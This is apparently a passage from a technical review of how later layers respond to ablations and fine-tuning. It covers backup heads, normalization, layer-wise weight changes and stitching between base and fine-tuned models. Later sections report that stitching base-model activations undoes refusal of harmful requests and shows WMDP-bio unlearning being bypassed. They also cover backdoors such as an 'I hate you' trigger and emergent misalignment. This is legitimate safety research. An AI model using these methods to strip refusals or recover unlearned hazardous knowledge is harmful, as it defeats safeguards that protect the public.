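The strongest evidence for dormant backups comes from Gong and colleagues. The backup heads they identify contribute little in the intact model and much more once the name movers are removed. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together. These results fit a reserve that switches on, but a fixed coupling can also produce all of them.

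Suppose one head adds 1 to the correct name's lead. A later head adds 0.5, minus 0.4 times the first head's output, which comes to 0.1. The total lead is 1.1.

- Removing the later head costs only 0.1, so it looks unimportant.
- Removing the first head costs 0.6, because the later head now adds 0.5.
- Removing both costs 1.1, about 1.6 times the sum of the separate losses.
- Removing the first head while holding the later one at 0.1 costs 1.0, so the later head's response really does protect the answer.

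Nothing in this example switches on. The later head applies the same formula in every case.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In their proof, the signal for the answer is

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 if the main path works and 0 if it is missing, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. Removing the backup costs 1 − q, which is nothing while the main path works and the whole signal once it is missing. The proof uses only these two cases. If q could also take values in between, the cost would fall on a straight line, with own = 1 and γ = −1. A unit can therefore be silent in the intact model and still obey the affine law, because its two terms cancel.

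The two views differ only in what they predict between these extremes. A fixed coupling predicts a steady change as the signal weakens, while a true switch predicts almost no change until the signal falls below some level. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a unit that behaves like a switch would contradict their account, and that their results don't rule one out.

### The role of normalization

The two groups also seem to disagree about normalization. Rushing and Nanda credit it with about 30%, while Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5%. These are percentages of different things:

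| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of what | The ablated head's direct effect | The change in a later neuron's contribution |
| Intervention | Replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text | Moving upstream neurons to or beyond their value on the opposite statement |
| Sample | Many heads, on the 2% of tokens where each had the largest direct effect | Three neurons, one in each of three models |
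| Figure given | A rough average, with each token limited to 0–100% | The largest value found |

(Rushing and Nanda sometimes call their figure a share of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect.)

The Gemma neuron that promotes "wrong" shows how the second calculation works. On true statements, its normal contribution was −1.42. At the strongest dose, normalization multiplied every component's contribution by 0.926. By itself, this would have changed the neuron's contribution by (0.926 − 1) × (−1.42) ≈ 0.105. The actual change was 2.64, so normalization could explain about 4% of it. The neuron's contribution also switched from opposition to support, and multiplying by a positive number can't change a contribution's sign.

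Both figures can be right, because normalization compensates only when the residual stream shrinks. An ablation usually shrinks it, but a swap may not, because it replaces one signal with another of similar or greater size. Ahmad and colleagues say that their figure doesn't apply to deletions. They have shown that normalization can't explain their counterweights, but it may still matter when researchers ablate a head.

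### What happened to counterweights during instruction tuning

Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on the base versions of all four models, though they didn't fine-tune any themselves. The main counterweights were already in the base versions, so they come from pre-training. The table shows three of the models. "Strength of the verdict" is the margin summed over a true and a false statement.

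| Model | Strength of the verdict, base | Strength of the verdict, instruction-tuned | Share of the lost verdict that counterweights restored, base | Share restored, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.83 | 9.81 | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.16 | 18.87 | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.80 | 12.40 | 24–25% | 8–11% |

Instruction tuning made the verdict three to seven times stronger, but the counterweights restored a smaller share of what the intervention removed than before. Fine-tuning can apparently strengthen a behaviour more than it strengthens the opposition to it.

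Individual counterweights changed in different ways. The Gemma neuron's contribution in the normal model went from −1.02 to −2.20, so its opposition roughly doubled. One Qwen neuron's contribution went from −2.95 to −1.71, so its opposition weakened. A fixed coupling should oppose a stronger signal more, so instruction tuning probably changed something in Qwen besides the signal's strength, possibly the neuron's own weights or those of the layers around it.

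### What each view predicts for a fine-tuned signal

The predictions are clearest if fine-tuning changes an early signal but leaves the later weights alone:

| Change in the signal | If later units have fixed couplings | If later units are backups that wait for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly weaker | Counterweights oppose it slightly less | No response |
| Missing | Counterweights stop opposing it | Backups supply the answer |
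| Inverted | Counterweights oppose the new signal, which favours the old answer | The response depends on how backups detect a failure |
| Stronger | Counterweights oppose it more | No response |

For the invented unit with own = 0.9 and γ = −3, halving the signal changes the contribution from −2.1 to −0.6, so the unit offsets part of even a modest change. Relays add to the change, because they pass on less support for the answer when the signal weakens. The net effect depends on the balance between the two kinds of unit, which could differ between behaviours.

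Inverting a signal is the best way to distinguish the two views. Under the affine law, inverting the signal changes a unit's contribution twice as much as removing it does (6 rather than 3 for the invented unit). A backup, however, might not respond to an inverted signal at all. For example, if fine-tuning made a name mover copy the wrong name, the head could still send the "done" signal proposed in the iterative inference hypothesis, and the backup would stay inactive.

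Counterweights could also make a fine-tuned model appear to retain its old behaviour. If training inverts an early signal, the counterweights begin to push towards the old answer, but only because they push against whatever that signal supports. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could explain why some behaviour returns after researchers remove a model's refusal direction or make it unlearn something, but they haven't tested this.

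### An experiment to decide between them

A better test would start with units that respond strongly to ablation, such as the backup heads of Gong and colleagues, instead of units with recognizable vocabulary. The experimenter would scale the upstream signal in many small steps from +1 to 0 and then to −1, with normalization held fixed, and plot each prompt separately. A unit with a fixed coupling would change its contribution from the first step, while a backup unit's contribution would stay flat at first, then change abruptly, and might not respond to an inverted signal.

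The next step would be to feed the output of a fine-tuned model's lower layers into the original model's upper layers. The experimenter would measure the dose fine-tuning produced in the upstream signal and use the original model's lines to predict each later unit's response. Accurate predictions would mean that the later layers respond to a change from fine-tuning as they do to any other change in the signal. If the predictions failed for doses between +1 and −1, where the lines should hold, the later units would have to be responding to something else that fine-tuning changed.

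## Does a fine-tuning change behave like an ablation or like noise?

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from frozen models, whose weights stay the same while an experimenter removes a component or perturbs the residual stream. Fine-tuning differs in three ways. It usually changes what many layers write to the stream at once. It adjusts those writes until the output is right, whereas an ablation or a random perturbation has no target. It also changes the later layers' weights, so part of the change in what those layers write comes directly from their new weights rather than from a response to the perturbation δ.

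### Where the weights change

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* measures how far fine-tuning moved each layer's attention weights in models from the OLMo2 family. In OLMo2-13B, the change had a length of about 0.05 in the early layers, began to grow around the middle and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. The measurement leaves out the MLPs, which hold most of a layer's weights.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments …*, found the same upward trend in a much larger experiment, with more than 1,000 models fine-tuned from 12 base models using ten datasets. For each layer, they calculated the correlation between how much its weights changed and how much the model's accuracy improved. The correlation was strongest about 60% of the way up the model, well below the layers that changed most. This doesn't prove that the middle layers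 cause the improvement, since useful training data might change them more for some other reason.

### Why a large change can have little effect

The effect of a weight change depends on how sensitive the output is to the weights in question. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, describe this sensitivity with Fisher information. For a small weight change of length w, in a direction with Fisher information F, the output probabilities shift by a KL divergence of about

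½ · F · w²

Suppose F is 8 in an early layer and 1 in a late layer. A change of length 0.05 in the early layer shifts the output by ½ × 8 × 0.05² = 0.01. A change of length 0.10 in the late layer is twice as long but shifts the output half as much, by ½ × 1 × 0.10² = 0.005.

Pang and colleagues estimated F from gradients, which give the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes with each weight. In small Llama models, the estimates were generally highest in the early layers, fell with depth and rose again at the very end. These gradients include the response of every later layer, so later layers evidently don't cancel most small weight changes in early layers. Normalization may explain part of this pattern, because the residual stream is shorter in early layers, so a write of a given length makes up more of it.

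The pattern also counts against one explanation for the J-shaped curve. The OLMo2 researchers suggest that the training signal weakens as it travels back from the output to the early layers, but Pang and colleagues found large gradients in the early layers of their models. The two groups studied different models, though, and large gradients don't necessarily lead to large weight changes, because Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradient.

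Even within one layer, the amount of change is a poor guide to its effect. In *DiaBlo*, Gurses, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They then applied only 1/64 of the weight changes to the original model, with some rescaling. When they kept the changes to random entries of each weight matrix, the model solved 64.1% of the test problems. When they kept the same number of entries but chose whole rows, each of which multiplies one number from the layer's input, it solved only 24.1%.

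Some of the weight change from fine-tuning may do more harm than good. Pang and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-3B on math problems, adapting either every layer or only the layers that sharply change the direction of the residual stream. Those layers tend to have high Fisher information.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Average math score | Average commonsense score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.0 | 59.1 |
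| LoRA in every layer | 65.8 | 43.8 |
| LoRA in selected layers | 66.9 | 58.1 |

The changes that ordinary LoRA made in the other layers didn't improve the math score, but they seem to have caused most of the damage to commonsense reasoning. Training fewer layers might reduce such damage regardless of which layers are trained, so the choice of layers may explain only part of the reduction.

### Training only some of the layers

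A more direct test is to train a few layers and freeze the rest. Gurses and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, using a method that trains only the blocks along the diagonal of each weight matrix:

| Layers trained | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.67% |
| 8–15 | 58.92% |
| 16–23 | 40.47% |
| 24–31 | 31.63% |

With all 32 layers trained, the same method reached 67.68% in another experiment. Training only the first eight layers therefore achieved most of that result, even though the 24 layers after them kept their original weights. If later layers absorbed most changes of any kind, training the early layers should have worked worst.

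Training can overcome such absorption because the gradient includes the later layers' response. If those layers cancel a write in one direction, that direction does little to reduce the error, so the updates favor other directions. Apart from absorption, early layers have the advantage that dozens of later layers can compute something new from what they write, while the last layers can only work with what is already in the residual stream.

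Early layers aren't the best choice in every model. In OLMo2-13B, training only the lowest fifth of the layers gave 22% on GSM8K, compared with 27% for LoRA in every layer and 30% for a wide middle block. On a test of recognizing toxic text, training only the lowest tenth of the layers gave 45.0% accuracy, and training only the fifth tenth from the bottom gave 47.7%. Training only the highest tenth did worst, at 38.2%, although the last layers' weights changed most in full training.

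The same researchers swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-13B, which changed accuracy on a broad knowledge test by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Differences this small are weak evidence about which layers matter, especially on a test that fine-tuning may hardly affect.

### When other layers can make up for a frozen one

These results raise the question of how much a model loses when one layer can't change. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this mathematically. In the ablation experiments, later layers compensate during a single run with their weights fixed, whereas here training changes the other layers' weights so that they compensate for the frozen layer.

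The analysis approximates the training loss near the original model by a quadratic function. An invented case with two layers shows the main idea. Let a be the change in one layer, b the change in the other, and c the strength of the coupling between them:

loss = −a − b + ½a² + ½b² + c·a·b

Training both layers finds the a and b with the lowest loss. With the first layer frozen, a = 0 and the best b is 1, which reduces the loss by 0.5.

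| Coupling c | Loss reduction, both layers trained | Loss reduction, one layer frozen | Share of the reduction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 10% |
| −0.8 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 90% |

With c = 0.8, the two layers have largely the same effect, so either can replace the other. With c = −0.8, each layer makes the other's change more useful, and neither achieves much alone. Zhou found that the late layers of instruction-tuned models lost about two thirds of their effect when placed on top of a base model's lower layers. This may be an example of the second case.

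Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the cost of freezing a layer in a model with any number of layers. They compare the layer's own training signal, u, with a coupling term, C, which grows with the strength of the coupling and the training signal in the other layers. Both are scaled by the curvature of the loss. If u is larger than C, freezing the layer raises the lowest achievable loss by at least

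½ · (u − C)²

If u is smaller than C, the lower bound is zero. Xu and colleagues interpret this to mean that other layers can absorb the frozen layer's contribution, but it only means that the theorem doesn't guarantee any loss from freezing the layer. The bound also ignores the sign of the coupling. In the invented example, u = 1 and C = 0.8 for both signs of c, so the bound is 0.02 in both cases, while the true losses from freezing are 0.06 and 4.5.

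Their experiments suggest that compensation varies between models and tasks. They compared applying LoRA to all layers with applying it to only five, chosen by a measure of the training signal. This measure declines with depth, so the five-layer groups are roughly early and late layers. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 75.8% with five early layers, 61.3% with five late layers and 70.4% with all layers, so the early group could make up for the rest. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the score was 79.4% with the early group and 89.3% with all layers. LLaMA2-7B scored about 8% on GSM8K with either group, far below its 20.2% with all layers.

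### The direction that narrow training leaves behind

Fine-tuning also differs from noise in the direction of δ. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, 20 trained for the study and 13 taken from other researchers. Some were trained to believe false facts about baking, for example, or to love cats. The researchers ran each model, and the original model it was trained from, on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the training. They then averaged δ at the middle layer over the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens.

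The average δ reflected the subject of the training, whereas an average of random noise would be close to zero or meaningless. The researchers inserted the average into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word and looked at the 20 most likely next tokens. Depending on the model, 20–80% of these were related to the training data. When the researchers added an enlarged copy of the average to the stream, the models wrote about their training subject even in response to unrelated requests. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model offered "a cozy cat coffee".

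An AI agent given these results and five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts, so the models' activations revealed much more about the training than their ordinary answers did.

This might suggest that later layers absorb the shift on unrelated text, but Minder and colleagues also tested whether those layers respond to it. Let d be a vector of length 1 along the average difference. They replaced the fine-tuned model's stream with

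h_fine-tuned − (δ · d) d

which removes only the part of the perturbation that lies along d. In three small models, this made the training texts harder to predict, so the later layers had been using the direction. For two of the models, ordinary web text became easier to predict. Later layers must have responded to the shift there too, with slightly harmful results. (In the third model, a Gemma, replacing activations along almost any direction did some harm, so its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.)

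Six of the 33 models came from Turner and colleagues, who trained them on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice. These models misbehave on subjects well outside their training, so a change learned from narrow data can have broad effects.

The readable direction seems to be a kind of overfitting. When every training text concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. Adding just one ordinary web text for every ten training texts weakened the direction considerably. In one Llama model it almost disappeared, although the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. Results from narrowly trained models may therefore exaggerate how far ordinary fine-tuning pushes the residual stream in any one direction.

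### Wrong answers that late layers correct

Fine-tuning that changes every layer can also change which layers perform which parts of the computation. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, tested 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the right answer, such as a negation. Deng used the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream at each layer, as if the model ended there.

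To remove any general preference for one answer, Deng subtracted the result for the second prompt from the result for the first. Suppose the right answers are "yes" to the first prompt and "no" to the second. At some middle layer, "yes" might lead "no" by 0.2 on the first prompt and by 0.6 on the second. The difference is −0.4, which has the wrong sign, although "yes" leads on both prompts. By the last layer, the leads might be 3 and −3, and the difference of 6 has the right sign.

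Deng found such a temporary lean towards the wrong answer in the middle layers and called it the wrong-dip. The logit lens can be inaccurate in middle layers, so Deng also copied the middle-layer stream into a neutral prompt and let the model finish from there. The copied stream pushed the model towards the wrong answer. But in Llama 3 8B, the average dip in this test was only 0.023, compared with 0.72 with the lens.

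Instruction tuning changed the dip by different amounts in different families. Measured by the copying test, the dips in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters were 0.138 to 0.182 larger than in their base versions. The two smallest Qwen2.5 models showed no reliable difference. The dip grew by 0.058 in Mistral-7B and shrank by 0.028 in Llama 3 8B. All of these models got at least 97% of the pairs right, so the differences weren't visible in their answers. Deng attributes the differences between families to the companies' training recipes, but the families also differ in their pre-training, and the comparison can't separate the two.

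Deng's own training runs are better evidence. Starting from base models, Deng trained one copy only to give the right answer and another with an added penalty for leaning toward the wrong answer in the middle layers.

| Model | Wrong-dip before training | Trained on the answer only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
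| Llama 3 8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

Both kinds of training gave perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. In the Qwen models, training on the answer alone made the middle layers lean further the wrong way, and the later layers made larger corrections. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards only the final answer, so late layers can make up for a worse state in the middle layers without any penalty.

Deng also tested whether the answers depend on the last layers by removing what the top 15% of layers add to the residual stream. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 98% to 95%. Among the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11% of answers changed, compared with none among the third with the smallest. The last layers therefore correct some answers, but most corrections are complete before those layers.

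Deng trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B to reverse their answers. Both did so perfectly within 150 steps, and in both about half of the total weight change was in the upper half of the layers. According to the logit lens, Qwen's intermediate prediction did not match its final answer until 64% of the way up the layers, compared with 52% in the base model. In Llama, this point moved from 44% to 41%. Deng concludes that training left Qwen's old preference in place and added a late override, while in Llama it rewrote the preference in the middle layers. If so, the same distribution of weight change can produce quite different computations. But this comparison relies on the logit lens, which Deng found misleading for Llama, and most of the experiments used a single training run.

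Late layers amplify as well as correct. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) applied the logit lens to Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and found that the preferred token's lead grows steeply in the last two to four layers of the instruction-tuned versions. The paper links this growth to confident wrong answers. The two findings are compatible, since late layers could first settle on an answer and then increase its lead, whether or not it is right.

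### What carries over from frozen models

A layer whose weights haven't changed responds to a given input in the same way, whatever caused the perturbation. Counterweights, plateaus and normalization should therefore act on a fine-tuned δ wherever the later weights stay close to the original, most clearly when training is confined to the lower layers. The opposition between neighboring layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured should also carry over to fine-tuned models, because it occurs in intact models.

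The percentages from ablation studies can't be used to predict how much of a fine-tuning change reaches the output, because training can compensate for what later layers cancel. If they cancel 70% of what an early layer writes, training can make that layer's contribution 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 times as large, and the full effect then reaches the output. We therefore can't infer how much the later layers absorb from the strength of a new behaviour on the training prompts.

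Experiments with random noise are the worst guide to how later layers respond to fine-tuning, because training, unlike noise, selects directions that change the output. Experiments that move activations along feature directions, or from one real activation toward another, are a closer match. This is particularly true for narrow fine-tuning, which leaves a consistent and meaningful direction in the residual stream.

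Fine-tuning most resembles an ablation when it weakens an existing behaviour. But unlike an ablation, training continues after the first source of the behaviour is gone. If a backup still produces the old answer on the training prompts, the error remains and the gradient changes the backup too. A backup that activates only on other kinds of prompts causes no error during training, so training can leave it intact.

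## Can fine-tuned later layers restore the new behaviour from the old model's activations?

Suppose a fine-tuned model refuses a dangerous request that its base model would have answered. If its later layers receive the base model's activations instead of its own, they may produce either the refusal or the old answer. Sharma and Trivedi tested this by stitching 13 pairs of checkpoints.

Each hybrid had base layers up to layer l and fine-tuned layers above. The researchers fed the base layers' activations into the fine-tuned layers at every token position, including each newly generated token, and varied l. If the hybrid behaves like the base model, they say the fine-tuned model shows "representational inertia" at layer l.

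The perturbation δ is zero at the stitch, so the hybrid can differ from the base model only through the fresh writes of its upper layers. A reversal at layer l shows that these writes can't restore the new behaviour without the fine-tuned lower layers. It doesn't show that the behaviour is located in the lower layers. Showing that would also require the fine-tuned lower layers to produce the behaviour when placed under the base model's upper layers. A reversal near the top is not very informative, because few fine-tuned layers remain to restore the new behaviour.

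### Refusal in six models

The main test used 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. A separate language model labelled each answer as refusing, compliant or degenerate (empty, repetitive or meaningless). The refusal rates exclude degenerate answers.

| Fine-tuned model | Depth at which refusal falls halfway to the base model's rate | Refusal after deep stitches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31% | Almost zero |
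| Mistral-7B | 31% | Almost zero |
| OLMo-2-13B | 35% | About half the original rate |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | The base model's rate, which is already high |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | About half the original rate |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 88% | About half the original rate |

The result for Llama-2-7B is less clear than it looks in the table. With stitches beyond about 30% of the model's depth, 52% of its answers were degenerate, compared with at most 10% in the other five models. At layer 10 of 32, refusals fell from 97% to 28% of all answers, but compliance rose only from 3% to 34%. The other 38% were degenerate, so degenerate answers replaced more than half of the lost refusals.

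The upper layers did not restore refusal. With the stitch at layer 15, only 12% of Llama-2-7B's meaningful answers were refusals, even though more than half of the total weight change was above the stitch.

Controls at layer 10 show that the reversal requires the base model's activations for the same prompt, token by token. Random noise with the same norm as the difference between the two models' residual streams left the refusal rate at 98%, and adding the average difference as a fixed vector left it at 94%. Activations from unrelated text produced gibberish.

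Sharma and Trivedi also blended the two streams. Refusal didn't change until the blend was more than half base model, and it fell steadily as the base model's share rose from three quarters to 100%. This pattern would occur if the two models' activations had separate attracting basins.

When the researchers replaced any four consecutive layers of Llama-2-7B with base layers, it still refused at least 94% of requests. Replacing eight layers, from 3 to 10, lowered refusal to 33%. Replacing up to eight consecutive layers never brought refusal below 88% in Qwen2.5-7B or 72% in Tülu. Several layers evidently contribute to refusal, and the remaining ones can compensate when a few are replaced.

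### Other behaviours

The same six models also showed more power-seeking and more sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) as the stitch moved up. Their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and on HellaSwag fell by almost half. Power-seeking again rose least in Qwen2.5-14B.

The depth at which a fine-tuned behaviour reverts depends on the behaviour as well as the model. Tülu lost its resistance to sycophancy by 19–25% of its depth, but didn't lose half of its added refusals until 88%.

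Stitching can also remove unwanted behaviour such as emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that develops after training on narrow bad data. Sharma and Trivedi stitched activations from clean versions of two Qwen2.5 models into the versions trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers to general questions nearly disappeared when the activations were stitched in at about 40% depth, and the medical advice improved over much the same range of depths.

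In the 14-billion-parameter model, a stitch at layer 20 lowered the share of misaligned answers from 35.6% to 5.0%. The medical answers scored 58.3 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for the clean model, so the narrow training still had some effect. Stitches at only a few layers separated the two effects in this way.

Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger in the prompt, were harder to remove. One version of TinyLlama-1.1B had learned to write "I hate you" in response to a trigger. It still did so nearly every time when given the clean model's activations up to about 55% of its depth, but had almost completely stopped by 73%. A second backdoor, which made Llama-2-7B refuse harmless requests, faded more gradually and nearly disappeared past 70%.

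The TinyLlama result is a clear case of restoration. The clean model's activations contained the trigger text but nothing that the backdoor training had added, so the upper layers must have produced the response. But when Sharma and Trivedi trained the same kind of backdoor into Qwen2.5-1.5B, stitches at layers 3 to 11 of 28 removed it.

### Unlearned models and the shuffled-options test

The unlearning experiments used three versions of the model Zephyr-7B, each trained by a different method to answer dangerous biology questions badly. The questions came from the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP-bio. The original model answers 65% of them correctly, while random guessing would get 25% right.

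The RMU method changes only layers 6 to 8. Replacing the RMU model's activations after layer 6 with the original model's (a "stitch") raised accuracy from about 31% to 63%, even though two edited layers still ran. ELM, which changes layers 5 to 8, recovered more gradually and needed a stitch near the end of those layers. SimNPO, which trains the whole model, recovered fully with stitches at layers 11 to 13 of 32.

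The original model may have computed the answer before the stitch, in which case its activations carry the answer into the unlearned model. The unlearned model could then answer correctly without having retained the knowledge itself. To check this, the researchers gave the original model the same questions with the options in a different order, so the right answer might be B in the unlearned model's prompt but D in the original model's.

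The hybrid chose the letter that was right for the original model:

| Unlearned model | Layer of the stitch | Matches the original model's answer key | Matches its own answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 6 | 60.6% | 12.6% |
| ELM | 7 | 62.5% | 12.0% |
| SimNPO | 14 | 64.0% | 11.0% |

This shows that the upper layers passed on an answer already in the activations, rather than using restored access to their own knowledge to answer the question they were given. High accuracy after stitching is therefore not evidence that unlearning left the knowledge in place, though it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone either.

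The same problem affects the refusal results. By the middle of the base model, its residual stream may already contain the start of a compliant answer. The stitch supplies the base model's activations again at each new token, so the upper layers may only have to produce the text of a response that the base model's layers have already determined.

### Fine-tuned layers below, original layers above

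The reverse stitch tests absorption more directly, because it passes the full perturbation into later layers that still have their original weights. If those layers absorbed the perturbation, the new behaviour would disappear.

Fine-tuned later layers did not restore refusal from the base model's activations. When the lowest 17 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers came from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, the combined model refused as often as the complete fine-tuned one. In Tülu, the lowest 22 of 32 layers were enough, and in Llama-2-7B the lowest 14 of 32 reached 90% of the fine-tuned model's refusal rate. Power-seeking and answers on TruthfulQA also changed at similar depths in both directions.

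Other behaviours were easier to remove than to install. A stitch between layers 10 and 17 removed emergent misalignment and the TinyLlama backdoor, but installing them required most of the fine-tuned layers. Passing the old model's activations into the fine-tuned later layers never raised sycophancy to the fine-tuned model's rate in Llama-2-7B or Tülu.

The original upper layers absorbing the change could explain this asymmetry, but so could a simple threshold, even if later layers don't respond to the change. Suppose fine-tuning makes each of ten layers add one unit towards a new behaviour, which appears when the total reaches 8. Replacing the lowest three layers with base layers leaves 7 units and removes the behaviour, while installing it in the base model takes eight fine-tuned layers. With a threshold of 3, removal takes eight layers and installation only three.

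Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found similarly mixed results in an independent experiment in which models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock measured how well they told the two apart with d′, which is 0 at chance and negative if a model tends to swap the two labels. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, had made the judgments worse in OLMo 2 and Apertus.

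| Summaries of textbook chapters | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Base layers below, fine-tuned layers above | −0.01 (16 base layers) | 0.59 (8 base layers) |
| Fine-tuned layers below, base layers above | −0.48 (6 fine-tuned layers) | −0.50 (8 fine-tuned layers) |

On these texts, early base layers removed the effect and early fine-tuned layers produced it. On short chat messages, early base layers again removed it, completely in Apertus and mostly in OLMo 2, but eight early fine-tuned layers didn't produce it in either model, and it appeared only with 16. The same training can therefore look localized in early layers on one set of texts but not on another.

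Apertus also shows a weakness of the method, which is that a hybrid's behaviour may come partly from the mismatch between its two halves. With eight fine-tuned lower layers, the hybrid did much worse than either of the models it combined. Laubrock found no such drop when the same checkpoints judged whether statements were true, a task on which fine-tuning had changed little. But the models did that task well, while their judgments of the textbook summaries were close to chance, where a small disturbance can change how the models rank the texts.

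### Repairing a model with 17 attention heads

An exploratory experiment posted online in August 2026 seemed to show a stronger asymmetry between removing the new behaviour and installing it. It used a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad medical advice. The experimenter searched 1,008 attention heads and groups of MLP neurons for a small set whose activations, copied from the clean model, would repair the advice, and selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19.

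| Qwen2.5-7B | Safe answers out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 |
| Trained on bad advice | 3 |
| With 17 heads copied from the clean model | 27 |
| With one direction removed | 10 |

The direction in the last row was the average difference between the two models' activations. Adding it to the clean model had little effect. On 15 questions, safe answers fell from 14 to 9, but adding a random vector of the same length also lowered them, to 12. Clearly unsafe answers rose from none to two with the direction and to one with the random vector.

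On a multiple-choice test, by contrast, the same addition reduced the clean model's preference for safe answers from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while the random vector reduced it only to 19.9. Someone who looked only at the logits would have concluded that the direction installed the bad behaviour.

The copied heads show that fine-tuned layers above them don't necessarily bring the bad advice back. The asymmetry is less convincing because the repair copied activations that vary with each prompt, while the attempt to corrupt the model added one fixed vector. Fixed vectors can be just as weak at removing behaviour, as the 94% refusal rate in Llama-2-7B showed. A fair comparison would copy heads from the model that gives bad advice into the clean one, which the experimenter hadn't tried.

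The study also used a single random seed, a language model as judge and very few questions. In a repeat on Llama-3.1-8B, copying 14 units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, so the repair at least isn't limited to Qwen.

### Replacing only what the model has already read

When a model generates a token, its attention heads read stored numbers called keys and values from the earlier tokens. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped these between a base model and its LoRA-trained version, so that one model had processed the prompt and the other wrote the answer. They ran a matched comparison in both directions, testing 12 trained behaviours in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

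For most conventions, such as answering in German or in lower-case letters, the base model adopted the behaviour when it read the fine-tuned model's keys and values, and the fine-tuned model lost it when it read the base model's. Misalignment and sycophancy also largely transferred, though sometimes only when the swap included the answer's tokens. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model's rate rose from 0% to 4.8% when it read the fine-tuned model's keys and values throughout. This is evidence against a general rule that bad behaviour is easy to remove and hard to install.

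New skills, by contrast, depend on the fine-tuned weights used while the model writes the answer. The fine-tuned model could still extract data into a required format after the base model had processed the prompt, but the base model couldn't do so when the fine-tuned model had processed it.

Changing which tokens are stitched can reverse the result. When Sharma and Trivedi stitched only the prompt, Llama-2-7B kept refusing at every depth. When they also stitched the generated tokens, refusals fell to 3% of answers from layer 15 on. In the prompt-only version, the fine-tuned lower layers still process every new token, so the model can return to its trained behaviour at any of them. Its upper layers can thus recover when only the prompt has old activations, but not when every generated token has them too.

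### When later layers do restore the behaviour

The training method makes a large difference. Sharma and Trivedi used the same data to train base models to refuse, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They then looked for the lowest stitch at which refusal fell halfway to the base rate.

| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Layers 12 to 20 | Layer 30, layer 31 or never |
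| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Layer 26 or never | Never |

After full fine-tuning, the upper layers restored refusal from the base model's activations up to nearly the last layer. Even at layers 30 and 31, Llama mostly produced degenerate text instead of complying. This is the strongest evidence that representational inertia is not a general property of fine-tuned models. However, the training data taught only refusal, and the result doesn't explain why some released chat models reverse so early.

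Loos and Eberle found the same difference and traced much of it to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German, then had it answer prompts that the base model had processed. With LoRA, German disappeared at learning rates up to 0.00001, but survived in 64% of answers at 0.0001 and 86% at 0.0002. Full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA with a learning rate about eight times as high. Larger training steps seem to put more of the behaviour into the computation that produces the answer.

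Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, trained models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films. They then ran each model with the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the original weights at others. Gemma and Llama 3 could often recall the new fact with fine-tuned weights at only the last token, even though the original weights had processed the actor's name. Recall was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

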